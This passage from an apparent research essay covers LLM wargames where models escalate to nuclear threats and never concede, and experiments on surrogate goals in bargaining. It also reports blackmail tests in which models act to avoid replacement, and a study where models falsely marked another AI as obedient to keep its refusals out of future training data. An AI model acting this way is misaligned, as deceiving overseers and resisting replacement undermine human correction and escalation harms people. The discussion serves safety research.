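In one game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and read its opponent's restraint as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, just before the deadline. This fits the earlier argument that an agent that knows when it will lose does not need to act early.

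When GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, one side lost territory throughout the 40 turns, yet neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. So the prospect of a final, irreversible loss may matter more than being behind. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Not every model reacted to the deadline either, as Claude's median stayed at about 850 with or without one.

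Even under pressure, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets and avoided cities. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents had made its chosen action more severe. Gemini chose all-out war once, and in another game it threatened to attack population centres. Both models used nuclear weapons or threats to avoid losing, and GPT-5.2 apparently tried to limit the suffering.

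Threats rarely made an opponent back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, and only 18 per cent once a side had used tactical weapons or gone further. The few successes involved a side that had already shown it would act on its threats. These percentages don't measure deterrence very well, because a threat can stop an opponent from escalating further without making it back down.

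No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make giving in harder for models to learn than escalating, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may be that, under the rules, every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a side that conceded had no assurance of better treatment afterwards.

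Payne describes territory as a stand-in for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If territory was the models' only goal, they were strictly opposed, so deterrence couldn't have worked. GPT-5.2's efforts to spare civilians suggest that it had another goal. But the low success rate of threats in this game is weak evidence about whether threats work between opponents whose goals overlap more.

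### Surrogate goals

If threats often fail, making them harmless when someone carries them out would help. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes an agent care as much about a harmless substitute as about the harm an extortionist would otherwise threaten.

In the earlier example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can spend $500 to destroy his $10,000. Bob now lets an AI agent decide for him, and makes it care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her destroying his $10,000. She can then threaten to burn the $500 instead. If the agent pays 70 per cent of the time in either case, and Alice carries out her threat whenever it refuses, her expected gain is 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $500 = $550 with either threat. Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × $1,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,700 if she threatens his money, but 0.7 × $1,000 = $700 if she threatens to burn her own, because he loses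 nothing when she burns it.

Alice neither gains nor loses by switching to the harmless threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, so that Alice would prefer the substitute. She would also have to believe that the agent really cared about the burned money. A weaker agent that enjoyed Bob's suffering would still press the button.

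The researchers tested whether language models could treat the two threats alike. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often it gave in.

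They compared four methods:

- The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on examples of the desired answers.
- A three-step method asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and then respond to the translation. Each step was a separate conversation, so the model didn't know when it answered that the original threat had been harmless.
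- The last method added fine-tuning for the translation step.

A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat about as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Rates of 40 and 43 per cent, for example, would be a close match. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as good and the simple prompt did much worse. One exception was the older GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

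The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to test whether the models had become too inclined to save it. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions.

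These experiments used old models and tested only the target of the threat. No extortionist had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The researchers also had to adjust their instructions because some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless ones. With more than two possible responses, it may be unclear which response to a harmless threat matches the response to a real one.

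The same idea might make the winner's punishments less cruel. If a weaker agent cared about a harmless substitute as much as about its own pain, the winner could threaten the substitute instead, and carrying out a failed threat would cause no suffering. Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test this, and a weaker agent would be unlikely to adopt such a goal unless it expected to be punished anyway.

### Motives and incentives for restraint

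The blackmail tests are the best evidence of behaviour that protects a model from replacement, though they don't show that the model has a lasting desire to survive. In Payne's games, models escalated in order to win. Neither shows a model harming someone for the sake of the harm. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers that come closer in tone, but they sacrificed nothing by giving them.

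A small change to the blackmail test could help separate these motives. The researchers could tell the model that nothing can stop the wipe and see whether it still reveals the affair. A spiteful model would still have a reason to reveal it, but an extortionist would not unless it cared about its reputation.

None of these tests offered a losing model a credible reward for restraint or threatened it with a further penalty for harm. In the blackmail scenario, the model would be wiped even if it behaved well, and nobody threatened it with anything worse if it didn't, so it had almost nothing more to lose by doing harm. The donations offered to Claude 3 Opus were closer to a reward for restraint, but that model was deciding whether to object to a task and wasn't facing defeat.

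Lynch and colleagues also asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The AI had refused to help with things like mass surveillance. The researchers told the models that transcripts marked as disobedient would be used to train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview falsely marked the AI as obedient in 85.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave models an honest way to object by adding an option to decline, this rate fell to 4.4 per cent, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 82.2 to 26.7 per cent.

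The models lost nothing by declining, and they may have expected that declining would keep the refusals out of the training data, just as a false label would. To test deterrence and settlement more directly, researchers could tell a model facing replacement that the company will keep a copy of it if it does no harm and delete every copy if it does. They could then vary how much reason the model has to believe the promise and the threat.
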